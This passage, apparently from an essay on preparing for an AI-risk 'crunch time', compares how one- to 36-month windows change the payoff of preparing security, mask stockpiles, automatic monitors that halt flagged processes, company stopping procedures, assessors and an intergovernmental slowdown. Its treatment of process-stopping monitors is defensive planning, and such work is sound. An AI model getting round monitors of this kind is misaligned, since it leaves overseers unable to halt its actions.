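With a one-month window, none of these responses arrives in time. Only measures already in place help, such as good security, a stockpile of masks, and monitors that automatically stop a flagged process. Because these monitors respond to alerts, they work even if nobody has recognised that crunch time has begun.

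If crunch time lasts six months, preparation is mainly useful for the cheap arrangements inside companies. Without it, the stopping procedure would be ready two weeks before the end, and the other two company measures would come too late. With 12 months, an unprepared company would complete all three, but much later than a prepared one, and preparing the assessors would become worthwhile. With 36 months, everything would be finished even without preparation, though the factories would open only a month before the end. Preparation would then matter most for the slow projects.

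The best choice therefore depends on how likely each window is. If all four are equally likely, preparing the slowdown gains the most, about five months on average, compared with four from preparing the tests. If the two shortest windows each have a 40% chance, the 12-month window 15% and the 36-month window 5%, preparing the tests gains 2.8 months on average and preparing the slowdown only about 1.2. These figures count months of use, and a month of a tested stopping rule may be worth more or less than a month of open factories.

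The averages also don't account for the extra time a slowdown would provide. If the agreement took effect after 10.5 months and extended the 12-month window to 36 months, the assessors would have 28.5 months to work instead of 4.5, and the factories would open in time. If the two governments took six weeks longer to agree, the slowdown would not start until the original 12-month window closed.
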